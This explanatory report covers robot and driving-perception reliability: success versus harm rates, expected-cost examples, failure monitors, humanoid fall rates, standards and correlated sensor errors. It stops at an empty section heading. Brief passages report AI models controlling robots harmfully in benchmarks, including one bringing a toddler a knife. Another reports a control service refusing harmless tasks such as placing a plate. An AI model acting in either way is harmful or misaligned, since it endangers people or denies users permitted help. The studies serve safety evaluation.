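To measure how much a robot's performance in unfamiliar conditions depends on the variety of its training, Physical Intelligence trained a second version of its π0.5 model without the data from robot arms installed in many other homes. Success on familiar kinds of objects fell from 83% to 57%. The rate at which the robot followed instructions fell from 86% to 66% with familiar objects. With new objects it fell about three times as far, from 94% to 33%, so a test with only familiar objects would have understated the loss.

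Figure found a similar effect. With the same hardware and task data, its robots succeeded in 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes with the company's large dataset of human behavior and 9% without it. Figure's previous model needed data from the site where it would work. According to 爱范儿, the new model matched the previous model's single-site success rate in homes it had never seen, with half as much data for adaptation.

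Weave, a company that folds laundry with Physical Intelligence's models, counts how often a person has to step in during a full load. Physical Intelligence reports that adding Weave's data from real use to the model's early training halved these interventions and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%.

Robots may now handle laundry almost as well in unfamiliar homes as in familiar ones. Sunday Robotics' robot, Memo, reached 99% success in homes where it had not been trained, according to humanoid.guide. It handled inside-out pants, blackout curtains, size 8XL shirts and clothes that someone knocked to the ground mid-fold. The result covers only one chore, though, and dropping laundry is less dangerous than dropping most household objects.

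Success in one simulator may not carry over to another. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), which proposes a set of checks for robots before they go into service, took an NVIDIA model that scored 97.65% on LIBERO and ran it on 68 industrial scenarios in a different simulator. The model failed all 68, while a simple scripted controller completed them all. A score of exactly zero suggests that the model couldn't interpret the second simulator's images or use its controls at all, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do in a real kitchen. But it does show that a simulated success rate shouldn't be used as p in the harm formula without trials in the real setting.

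### Success and harm are different measurements

Even a precise success rate for the right home would not measure how much harm the robot does. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured success and harm separately. It tested general-purpose AI models, which controlled a robot arm directly, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones, each built around a hazard. In one task, a laptop lies between a cup and its coaster. In another, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the arm is lifting a dumbbell toward the basket.

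Each run counts as harm, safe success or safe incomplete. Harm includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, and a robot that causes harm gets no credit for finishing the job. Safe success means doing the job without harm, or stopping in time if the job itself is dangerous. Safe incomplete means causing no harm but not finishing a safe job.

Zhu and colleagues also built a safeguard, called LEASH, that leaves the controlling model unchanged. A second, faster model looks at the camera images and scores how safe the next step is. It checks the instruction before the task begins, each movement before the arm makes it, and each pour or opening of the gripper just before it happens. If the score is too low, the controlling model has to find another way or give up. Both models read the same written safety rules. The simulated results, from 276 runs per row, were:

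| Controlling model | Harm | Safe success | Safe incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 79.0% | 9.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra with LEASH | 0% | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 72.1% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with LEASH | 1.4% | 78.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 75.0% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon with LEASH | 5.8% | 79.7% | 14.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 23.2% | 15.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna with LEASH | 12.7% | 51.1% | 36.2% |

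With LEASH, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell by 11.2 percentage points, while its safe success rate rose by only 1.8 points. Most of the improvement came from harmful runs turning into unfinished ones, so success rates alone would make LEASH look barely effective.

The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, is a more extreme case. In 39 runs on a smaller set of tasks, it caused no harm but succeeded only 28% of the time, which would make a household robot safe but nearly useless. It would not even put a plate on the table after being told that the user had a peanut allergy.

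The physical tests are too small to support a claim of zero harm. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in two of 13 physical runs without LEASH and in none of 13 with it. Chance could easily produce that difference, and 13 runs without harm are still consistent with a harm rate as high as 21%. The evidence that LEASH reduces harm is stronger across the four models that caused no physical harm with it, because the same four caused harm in 12 of 52 runs without it. With LEASH, each of the four completed 11 of the 13 tasks, and all failed the same two, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a knife. None of these rates applies to an ordinary home, where most tasks don't contain a trap.

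A robot can also do harm by completing its task. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in text, but when controlling the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A test of fetching and carrying would count those as 30 successes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to expose failures, so the 30% is not an estimate for real homes.

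Kim builds this distinction into the rule for deployment. To pass ROBOGATE, a robot must succeed in at least 92% of attempts, have no collisions, drop objects in no more than 3% of attempts, and stay within limits on speed and missed grasps. Kim's simulations show why a success rate alone would not be enough. For an arm with a two-finger gripper, 38% of failures were timeouts, 27% were dropped objects, 20% were collisions and 15% were missed grasps. An arm with a suction gripper failed 2,568 times in 10,000 attempts, but every failure was a missed grasp, which would waste time but break nothing. The suction tests varied fewer conditions, so the comparison slightly disadvantages the two-finger gripper.

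Kim's thresholds are for industry and would be loose for a home. A robot that handles 300 objects a day and drops 3% of them drops nine a day. The ban on collisions is also weaker than it looks, because a robot that collides in 4% of attempts could still complete 68 scenarios without a collision.

### A year in one home

Suppose that a home robot handles 300 objects a day and succeeds with 99% of them. It fails three times a day, or about 1,100 times a year. Suppose also that 90% of the objects are towels and other soft things, 9.9% are glasses and plates, and 0.1% are cups or pans of hot liquid, which comes to about two a week. The shares and costs below are illustrative, and the failure probability is the same 1% for everything:

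| Object | Failures per year | Share that do harm | Cost of one harmful event | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towels and soft items | 986 | all | $0.10 | $99 |
| Glasses and plates | 108 | 1 in 4 breaks | $15 | $407 |
| Hot liquid | 1.1 | 1 in 20 scalds someone | $50,000 | $2,738 |
| All | 1,095 | | | about $3,240 |

The owner would mostly notice the towels, followed by the 27 glasses and plates broken in a year, about one every two weeks. But 84% of the expected cost comes from scalds, which happen at a rate of one every 18 years.

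Suppose the developer makes the robot ten times as reliable with towels. The overall success rate rises from 99% to 99.8%, which would look like a major advance, but the expected cost falls by only $89, less than 3%. If the owner instead forbids the robot to carry hot liquids, the success rate stays at 99% but the expected cost falls to about $500.

The result therefore depends mostly on the assumptions about hot liquid, for which the trials provide the least evidence. The expected cost of scalds is proportional to each factor in its row. It rises from $2,738 to $10,950 if one spill in five scalds someone, and falls to about $550 if one in 100 does. The 1% failure probability is no more certain, because it is an average over a mix of objects, mostly towels. If the robot is five times as likely to fail with hot pans, as Physical Intelligence's robots are with jeans, the expected cost of scalds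 rises to about $13,700, even though the overall success rate still rounds to 99.0%.

A developer who had tested the robot on 20 hot drinks without a spill could rule out only spill probabilities above 14%. At 14%, the robot would spill 15 times a year and scald someone in about three years out of four, at an expected cost of $38,000 a year. To rule out probabilities above 1%, the developer would need about 300 carries without a spill. This home would need almost three years to reach that number, so the evidence has to come from tests that concentrate on hot liquid.

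The example leaves out everything the robot does with its own body, including falls if it has legs.

### Stopping before the failure

An owner who wants the robot to carry hot drinks can reduce the harm by catching failures early, even if the success rate stays the same. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called FIPER that raises an alarm during a task if the robot seems likely to fail. It learns only from successful runs, so nobody has to collect examples of spills to train it.

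FIPER sounds an alarm only when two signals, each added up over a short window of time, both exceed their thresholds. The first signal measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A small neural network is trained on images from successful runs to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random settings. It copies badly on images unlike those it was trained on, so a large copying error means that the scene is unfamiliar. The second signal measures how uncertain the robot's policy is about what to do next. FIPER has the policy generate many possible next movements for the same moment and calculates how widely they scatter. Because both signals must be high, an unfamiliar scene that the robot can handle should not set off the alarm.

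Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. They set the thresholds using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and only ten for each real one. The version with the best combined score for accuracy and speed caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the time allowed, but it also raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. A stricter method of setting the thresholds guarantees a limit on false alarms in familiar conditions. With this method, FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. Neither version guarantees a limit on missed failures, because setting one would require examples of failure.

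In the example home, the more sensitive version would catch nearly all of the three daily failures, but it would also sound 104 false alarms a day during the 297 successes, so nobody would keep it switched on. The false-alarm rate might be lower in practice, because Römer and colleagues deliberately included unfamiliar conditions in their tests, but it would have to be much lower to be acceptable.

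The same monitor becomes practical if the owner uses it only for hot liquid. Of about 110 carries a year, it would interrupt 38 that were going well, or about one every ten days, and it would catch about nine in ten of the carries heading for a spill. The expected cost of scalds would fall from $2,738 to about $250, if the rates measured with blocks and chairs hold for cups and the robot can stop in time. The robot would also have to stop in a safe position, such as holding the cup still over a table rather than over a child.

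General-purpose AI models can similarly monitor a robot policy and reject bad movements. Anthropic finds that newer models are better at recognizing when a proposed action will fail, but that a supervised robot still does slightly worse overall than one running the policy alone.

### Choosing where to fail

A monitor does nothing about failures that give no warning, such as a gripper that suddenly loses power. For these, the robot can choose a path on which a drop would do little damage, the idea behind the four-path simulation by Nguyen and colleagues. Their planner compares paths by a single cost:

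**path cost = movement + w × Σ (chance that a failure at this point hits something × severity)**

The sum runs over every point on the path and everything the object could hit, and w sets how heavily damage counts relative to movement. The probability of failure doesn't appear because the planner treats failure as certain and looks only for where it would do the least harm.

A small detour can greatly reduce severity. The shortest of the four paths, with a movement cost of 1.28, was also the worst, with a severity of 5.6. Another path required 6% more movement and had a severity of 0.4, a fourteenth as much. The safest path required 44% more movement than that one, but was safer by so little that the difference may be due to chance.

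With w set to 1, however, the formula picks the shortest and most harmful path, because its total of 1.710 is slightly lower than the small detour's 1.722. The geometric model's predicted severities, 0.43 and 0.36, differ too little to offset the detour's extra length. The planner would choose the detour only if w were above about 1.2. An owner would do better to set w high, since the extra movement takes a second or two and the predictions of damage are poor.

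In the example home, a path that kept hot drinks away from people might lower the chance that a spill scalds someone from one in 20 to one in 100. The expected cost of scalds would fall to about $550 a year, with just as many spills. But the robot would need data on where the people are and which objects are dangerous or fragile. Nguyen and colleagues set each object's sensitivity value by hand, 10 for the most sensitive objects and 2 for the rest, and they suggest that AI models could estimate these values from camera images.

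## How often humanoid robots fall, per step and per hour

The cost estimates for the household robot left out falls. Cutting the power is the simplest safeguard in robotics, and it leaves an industrial arm in a safe state because brakes hold the joints. But a humanoid robot has to keep correcting its balance even when it stands still, so it collapses if it loses power.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, whose only protection was a remote emergency stop. The company added an external safety controller, but this created a new cause of falls because the robot fell when communication with the controller failed.

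Agility then gave the robot an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that this kind of stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and cuts the power afterwards. Digit's power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The battery, motors and balance software must therefore keep working during the stop, so it may fail in some of the situations that call for it, such as when a knee joint breaks. The controller meets performance level d, the second highest of five reliability grades for safety functions, but the grade doesn't cover the robot's balance. Agility decided that these measures still couldn't guarantee people's safety, and every Digit it has deployed works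 behind barriers.

### From steps to hours

For a walking robot, it is convenient to count each step as an attempt and each fall as a failure. At two steps a second, a robot takes 7,200 steps an hour, or 720,000 in 100 hours. To fall only once in 100 hours on average, its chance of falling must be 1 in 720,000 per step, or about 1.4 in a million. Even at that rate, it would fall during roughly one of every ten 10-hour shifts.

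Robots at work may walk much less than that. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* estimates that its Figure 02 humanoid took 1.2 million steps in 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. That is 960 steps an hour, or one every four seconds or so, presumably because loading parts involves a lot of standing. The pace makes a large difference to the time between falls:

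| Failure probability per step | Time between falls at 7,200 steps an hour | Time between falls at 960 steps an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 in 100,000 | 14 hours | 104 hours |
| 1 in 720,000 | 100 hours | 750 hours |
| 1 in 100 million | 13,900 hours | 104,000 hours |

The first row corresponds to 99.9% reliability per step, at which a robot would fall about once every 1,000 steps. That is too often for warehouse work, although 99.9% sounds good for most machines. Oliver Ortlieb, a co-founder of Ultra Robotics, told a panel in June 2026 that autonomy and hardware would take a long time to reach even 99.9%, Manufacturing Dive reports. He was talking about the reliability of whole systems at customers' sites, not of individual steps.

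The table also assumes that only steps cause falls. A humanoid can fall while standing, if a motor fails or someone bumps into it, and it can fall while carrying out an emergency stop. A fuller conversion is:

**falls per hour = steps per hour × falls per step + stops per hour × falls per stop + falls per hour from other causes**

The middle term can dominate. If the early Digit with the external controller had lost its connection once every 100 hours and fallen each time, it would have fallen that often even if every step had succeeded.

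A robot's overall fall rate also depends on the mix of floors it walks on, just as the warehouse machine's failure rate depended on its mix of boxes and bags. Suppose a robot falls once in 10 million steps on smooth concrete and once in 10,000 on thick carpet, and takes 1% of its steps on carpet. Its overall probability of falling is about 1.1 in a million per step, and about nine in ten falls happen on carpet. In a fully carpeted office, it would fall on average once every hour and a half at a walking pace.

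The same floor can make recovery harder. Fauna Robotics, a startup that Amazon bought in March 2026, had trained its robots to get up after a fall. Its co-founder Josh Merel told the June panel that this mostly worked on a range of floors, but that a rough, high-friction carpet in one office interfered with it. A robot that can't get up needs a person's help, which makes each fall more expensive and brings someone close to an unstable machine.

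### What the developers report

No operator of humanoid robots seems to publish falls per hour. The two best-documented deployments provide hours of use and amounts of work, but not the number of failures that an analyst would need:

| | Figure 02 at BMW | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of operation | over 1,250 | over 65,000 |
| Work done | over 90,000 parts | over 100,000 totes at one warehouse |
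| Steps | about 1.2 million | no figure |
| Task success | target above 99% | about 98% |
| Human interventions | target of zero per shift | no figure |
| Falls | no figure | no figure |

Figure's robots loaded sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture, three parts per cycle, with a tolerance of 5 millimeters. They loaded 90,000 parts in about 30,000 cycles, at 240 cycles per ten-hour shift, so the target success rate of more than 99% would allow about two bad cycles a shift. Figure also aimed for shifts in which nobody had to pause or reset the robot. It mentions logging these interventions but reports only the targets, not the results. It says hardware failures were "minimal" and that the forearm failed most often.

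The missing failure count could matter a lot, because the robots ran for much longer than the required cycle time implies. BMW's process required an 84-second cycle, so 30,000 cycles would have taken 700 hours. The robots ran for 1,250 hours, or 150 seconds per cycle. They may have spent the extra 550 hours waiting for the production line, working slowly or recovering from failures, and each explanation implies a different level of reliability.

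Digit's record is much longer. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports over 65,000 hours and nine customer facilities, although TMTPost's *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”*, a Chinese column on Agility's stock-market listing, describes the nine as sites where customers have committed to a deployment. It also gives the 98% figure for task accuracy, which would mean about 2,000 errors in 100,000 totes. Those errors could include falls as well as minor mistakes, such as putting a tote down crookedly.

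The hours and the tote count probably describe different activities. At a car-parts factory run by Schaeffler, Digit takes about a minute to carry a basket to a conveyor. At that pace, 100,000 totes would take about 1,700 hours, less than 3% of the total hours. The total hours don't separate walking from standing, or one generation of robot from the next. The tote count comes from a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. In August 2026, GXO said it had tried humanoids in 45 pilots and had none in production that year.

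Without a count of falls, nobody outside these companies can calculate the expected harm from their robots or check whether a new model falls less often than the last one. If Figure 02 never fell in its 1,250 hours, the rule of three would put its rate below one fall per 417 hours. If Digit never fell in its 65,000 hours, the same rule would put its rate below one per 21,700 hours. But Agility hasn't claimed that Digit never fell, and a useful count would also have to include falls that a tether or a person prevented.

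### Predicting falls after damage

A robot's chance of falling also changes as it wears out, and measuring the new chance by experiment means letting the robot fall. In *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, Iqbal and Kumar (2026) looked for an easier way to measure this. They simulated two Unitree robots, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1, with up to three weakened joints, extra weight and slippery feet. Each robot kept its original walking program.

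The damaged robot first makes two short test walks on terrain such as flat ground or a gentle slope. The system records whether the robot succeeds, how long it takes, how much energy it uses, how its speed and pitch change, and how often each leg reaches the limit of its strength. A statistical model trained on 200 other damaged robots then estimates how the robot would do on harder terrain, such as stairs, boxes and rough ground.

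Iqbal and Kumar scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the model rates a crossing that succeeds above one that fails. Guessing scores 0.5. They compared the test walks with using the average of all the damaged robots, and with having each robot try every hazardous terrain four times:

| Method | Go2: AUC | Go2: falls per robot | H1: AUC | H1: falls per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from before the damage | 0.60 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |
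| Average of damaged robots | 0.67 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Two walks on flat ground | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Two selected test walks | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Four tries at every hazard | 0.87 | 17.5 | 0.85 | 15.9 |

The two selected walks predicted hazards about as well as direct trials, in which half of all attempts ended in a fall. For the humanoid, most of the gain came from watching it walk on flat ground. The selected walks were safer than the direct trials, but they still produced 0.07 falls per two walks. Each walk lasted ten seconds at most, so that is at least 12 falls an hour, and a real H1 would need something to catch it. Results from before the damage predicted hazards worst, which is a reason not to rely on a fall rate measured when a robot was new.

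The predictions are useful only if they change where the robot goes. In each simulated mission, the robot could take a direct route with three hazards, a mixed route with one, or a long detour with none, or it could decline to go. Iqbal and Kumar multiplied the robot's chances of completing each stretch of a route and counted the route as feasible if the result was at least 70%. They allowed the planner to choose an infeasible route in at most 5% of the missions it was offered, on average.

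One kind of planner learned only which route was best and declined the mission when its confidence was too low. It declined 32% of missions with Go2 and 57% with H1. Planners that predicted the outcome of every route could switch to a safer one instead, and they declined 7–8% with Go2 and 35–36% with H1. Penalizing infeasible routes during training brought the first kind much closer to the second, but the best penalty depended on the limit, while the same predictions could be used when the limit changed.

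The limit applies to route choices and does not cap falls. It also counts declined missions in the denominator, so a planner that declined every mission would meet it. One of the outcome planners chose an infeasible route for H1 in 4.1% of all missions, which is 6.4% of those it accepted. "Feasible" is a weak label because it rests on two trials of each stretch. A robot that passes both could still fail that stretch up to 78% of the time, at 95% confidence. The simulated robots never walked a whole route because Iqbal and Kumar combined results from separate stretches, so a stumble on one stretch couldn't affect the next.

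### The energy of a fall and the people nearby

The energy that a fall releases is mass × gravity × the drop in the robot's center of mass. Digit weighs about 65 kilograms and is 1.75 meters tall. If its center of mass starts halfway up its body and ends about 10 centimeters above the floor, it drops 0.78 meters and releases about 500 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 10 meters. The newest model, Digit 5, can carry 50 pounds, which would add about 220 joules if the load fell from a height of one meter.

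Most of this energy goes into the floor and the robot itself. The robot would also hit a standing person partway through its fall, and at 45 degrees it has released only about a third of the energy. But someone kneeling beside the robot, or pinned between it and a shelf, could take much more of the impact.

The chance that a falling robot hits someone depends on how crowded the floor is. A robot 1.75 meters tall falls across a strip about as long as its height and about 1 meter wide, allowing for the width of the robot and of a person. The strip's area is therefore about 1.75 square meters. With one worker per 100 square meters, spread evenly, about 1.75% of falls would hit someone if nobody moved away in time.

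If a warehouse had 150 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year and falling once every 100 hours, they would fall 3,000 times a year and hit about 52 people. Barriers greatly reduce the number of people hit, but not the number of falls. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, describes the enclosure for each robot as a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls", which is 18.6 square meters if the units are feet. If a worker is inside each enclosure with a standing robot for two hours a year, three falls a year happen with someone inside. The strip covers 9% of the enclosure's floor, so the robots would hit someone about once every three and a half years.

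This estimate is optimistic in one respect, because people usually enter an enclosure when something has gone wrong, and a malfunctioning robot is more likely to fall. The walls also have to withstand a fall, because a robot standing in the middle of an enclosure 10 feet (3 meters) wide is 1.5 meters from the side walls, which is less than its own height.

To make an open floor as safe as the enclosures by reducing falls alone, the robots would have to fall about 186 times less often, or once in 18,600 hours. By the rule of three, showing this rate would take about 56,000 hours without a fall, nearly as many hours as Digit has accumulated in total.

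Agility is also trying to reduce the harm from each fall. Digit 5 uses sensors to detect people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. If it sat down in time 99 of every 100 times a fall would have hit someone, the 52 people hit each year would become about one every two years, even if its walking didn't improve. Sitting helps more than stopping because a robot that stops on its feet can still fall. But sitting would protect fewer people if the fault that makes the robot fall also disabled the detection. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain a bigger risk near people than similar robots on wheels.

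### What the safety standards require

Existing standards don't fully cover a machine that can fall over. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose second part covers integrating a robot into a workplace. According to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website, the 2025 edition of that part took over limits on force and pressure from an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. These limits suit an arm, which presses less hard when its motors exert less force. But in a fall the force comes from gravity, and weakening the motors may make a fall more likely. Agility lists ISO 10218 among the standards it built Digit to meet, but according to a proposal to ISO, the international standards body, the standard doesn't address the risks of moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for personal-care robots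 doesn't apply in industry.

The proposed remedy is ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It covers all significant hazards from these robots in normal use and foreseeable misuse, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part will cover how to integrate the robots into a workplace. Novanta, a company that is helping to write the standard, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the group wants to specify safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. For example, the standard could limit how often falling robots hit people, and a manufacturer could meet that limit by improving balance, improving detection or putting up a wall.

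The standard was a working draft in June 2025, and ISO now lists it as a committee draft under consultation, with a wider vote and final approval still to come. Novanta says development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication in mid-2028. China has separately proposed at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading what the robots can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A shared test might make fall rates comparable.

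The lack of a standard has already affected sales. Amazon tested two Digits in 2023, in an area closed to its workers. TMTPost reports that when Amazon and Agility discussed using more of them, Amazon said certifying its own wheeled robots had taken three or four years and questioned how a robot that has to balance could be certified. Agility plans to deliver Digit 5 to its first customers in the first half of 2027, about a year before the standard is due.

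## When missed camera frames become missed pedestrians

Digit 5 has to detect a person before it can sit down to protect them, and an automated car has to detect a pedestrian before it can brake. Developers usually test detectors on single images. The detector draws boxes around the pedestrians it finds and gives each box a confidence score. Under a common rule, which *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) uses for pedestrians, a box is correct if its overlap with the labeled box is at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. The standard scores come from counting boxes:

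- Recall is the share of labeled pedestrians that the detector finds. The miss rate is the remainder.
- Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real pedestrian.
- Average precision combines the two. Accepting boxes with lower confidence raises recall and usually lowers precision, and average precision is the mean precision across all levels of recall.

None of these scores is a rate of harm, partly because they weight all objects equally. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that missing a parked car 50 meters away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 meters ahead on a collision course. The scores also don't depend on the order of the images, so a detector that briefly loses every pedestrian can have the same recall as one that never detects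 a few of them.

### From frames to encounters

If a camera records ten frames a second and always has a pedestrian in view, a detector that misses the pedestrian in 1% of frames will miss 360 frames an hour. Nearly all of these misses are harmless, because the detector finds the same person a tenth of a second later. Ten misses in a row are more serious, because a car at 45 mph travels 20 meters in the second they last. If misses were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be 0.01^10, or 10^−20, and it would happen about once every 300 billion years of driving.

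But a person in dark clothing in one frame is still in dark clothing in the next. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 throughout the encounter, because of clothing, pose or light, and misses the others in 0.9% of frames, independently. The miss rate per frame is still 1%, but the miss rate per encounter is completely different:

**P(missed frame) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.009 ≈ 0.01**

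**P(missed encounter) = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.009^10 ≈ 0.001**

The difficult pedestrians account for a tenth of the missed frames and practically all of the missed encounters. If the car has two encounters an hour in which it needs to brake for a pedestrian, it misses one every 500 hours. The table compares this detector with two improved versions:

| Detector | Recall per frame | Missed encounters | Time between them |
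|---|---|---|---|
| All misses independent | 99.0% | 1 in 10^20 | 5 × 10^19 hours |
| 1 pedestrian in 1,000 always missed | 99.0% | 1 in 1,000 | 500 hours |
| Same, with half as many ordinary misses | 99.45% | 1 in 1,000 | 500 hours |
| Same, with 90% of the difficult pedestrians fixed | 99.09% | 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 hours |

A developer who chose by recall would pick the third detector, even though the fourth misses a tenth as many encounters. Real pedestrians don't divide this neatly into two groups. If the detector missed difficult pedestrians in 90% of frames instead of every frame, it would still miss about 35% of them in ten frames in a row, far more than if its misses were independent.

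The harm formula can include missed encounters as hazardous failures, using the share of missed encounters that end in a collision. Other sequences of errors can also be dangerous. *The missing link* (2021), which presents a method for arguing that a perception system is safe, gives the example of a detector that repeatedly misplaces an oncoming vehicle. The car then misjudges the vehicle's speed and makes a hazardous left turn. The method gets from single-frame errors to sequences with a different formula for each set of conditions, because the conditions affect how the errors are related.

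### Evidence that misses persist

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. Its example is a distant car that the detector missed, probably in part because black surfaces absorb the lidar's laser light. The paper proposes giving each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", much like the two groups above.

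Tests of automatic emergency braking suggest that clothing can be one of these features. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h toward a mannequin crossing the road at night, varying its clothing and the street lighting. The cars hit it in 59% of 167 trials, but that average describes none of the three. The Honda hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%.

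The Honda never slowed for a mannequin in a reflective jacket. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for one with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, although both slowed in some trials when the mannequin wore plain black clothing. Ten more frames, or ten more trials, may therefore do little to protect a person wearing such strips. The tests measured braking, so the cars may have detected the mannequin and failed at a later stage, but clothing would be unlikely to matter so much unless it affected detection or classification.

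AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that these systems avoided 60% of nighttime impacts in 2025 tests by AAA, the US motorists' association, up from none in 2019. The effects of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### What tracking can bridge

A tracker links detections from frame to frame and estimates where an object is when the detector misses it. In an example in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and a crash follows after five more. Shorter gaps do no harm. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also found that once the detector found the vehicle in about 75% of frames, raising that share prevented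 no more collisions, while the length of the gaps mattered much more.

Trackers differ greatly in how long they can follow a pedestrian without new detections. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) compared seven trackers using the same detections of pedestrians, recorded by a robot on a university campus. Their scores on a standard overall measure were close, ranging from 24% to 30%. After one second without a detection, however, the best tracker still had the right person in roughly the right place in 45% of cases, the second best in 37%, and the other five in less than 1%. Some of those five recognized the person again once the detections returned, but until then the robot would have been planning its path without taking that person into account.

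Tracking doesn't help with the one pedestrian in 1,000 whom the detector never finds, because it needs a first detection to carry forward. A different kind of sensor might find that person.

### Several sensors, and the case for testing them separately

A second sensor, like a spare robot, helps less the more often it fails along with the first. If a vehicle encounters two pedestrians an hour, its camera misses one in 1,000 and its radar independently misses one in 100, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once every 50,000 hours on average. If the radar instead misses half of the pedestrians the camera misses, this happens once every 1,000 hours.

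Sensors of different types can share a weakness. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that both radar and lidar software can struggle to tell stationary objects from the background, so both may miss the same object. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes faults that arise before the system combines the sensor data, such as frozen or delayed frames. A calibration fault can make objects appear in the wrong place while each sensor still appears to work normally. In Kidd and Spivey's tests, two of the three cars did badly. Two of the three had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the cars that did badly had both.

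Whether sensors fail independently also determines how much testing they need. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, aimed for fewer than one safety-critical sensing mistake per billion hours. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, or a year's driving by 3.3 million cars. They instead proposed building three sensing subsystems on different technologies and testing each one separately.

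Each subsystem judges whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. A dangerous situation therefore goes unnoticed only if at least two subsystems miss it. A false alarm also needs two subsystems to be wrong at once. Suppose each subsystem has a probability of at most p per hour for each kind of mistake, and any two make the same kind of mistake together at most c times as often as they would if independent:

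**P(two given subsystems both wrong) ≤ c × p²**

There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake, so the total is at most 6cp². If c is 1, a p of about 1.3 in 100,000 hours is enough to meet the target. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 230,000 hours without a mistake, which is practical. (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the order of magnitude as 10^5.)

The weak point is c. If two subsystems have the same p and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p), so c is roughly 1 + ρ/p. When p is tiny, even a small correlation makes c large. If p is 1.3 in 100,000, a correlation of 0.001 makes joint mistakes nearly 80 times as likely as they would be if the errors were independent, and a correlation of 0.6 makes them about 46,000 times as likely.

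*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports correlations of about 0.6 between the errors of image-recognition networks, even when the networks had different designs and training data. Training the networks to make independent errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made each network less accurate. Giving them different views of a three-dimensional object, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better, but the errors were still far from independent. These were toy problems, such as recognizing digits, so 0.6 is not an estimate for a camera and a radar. But the results show that developing systems separately doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

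Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that fog makes the camera miss objects but makes the lidar report ghosts, or objects that aren't there. Since they count misses and ghosts separately, these errors don't count as a joint mistake. They also expect a car with degraded sensors to slow down, which makes an unnecessary stop less dangerous. This is a reasonable answer for fog, but it doesn't cover a stationary object that both radar and lidar treat as background. Developers also can't easily check c by driving, because counting such rare joint mistakes would take the billions of hours that the method was meant to avoid.

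### The crash in Tempe

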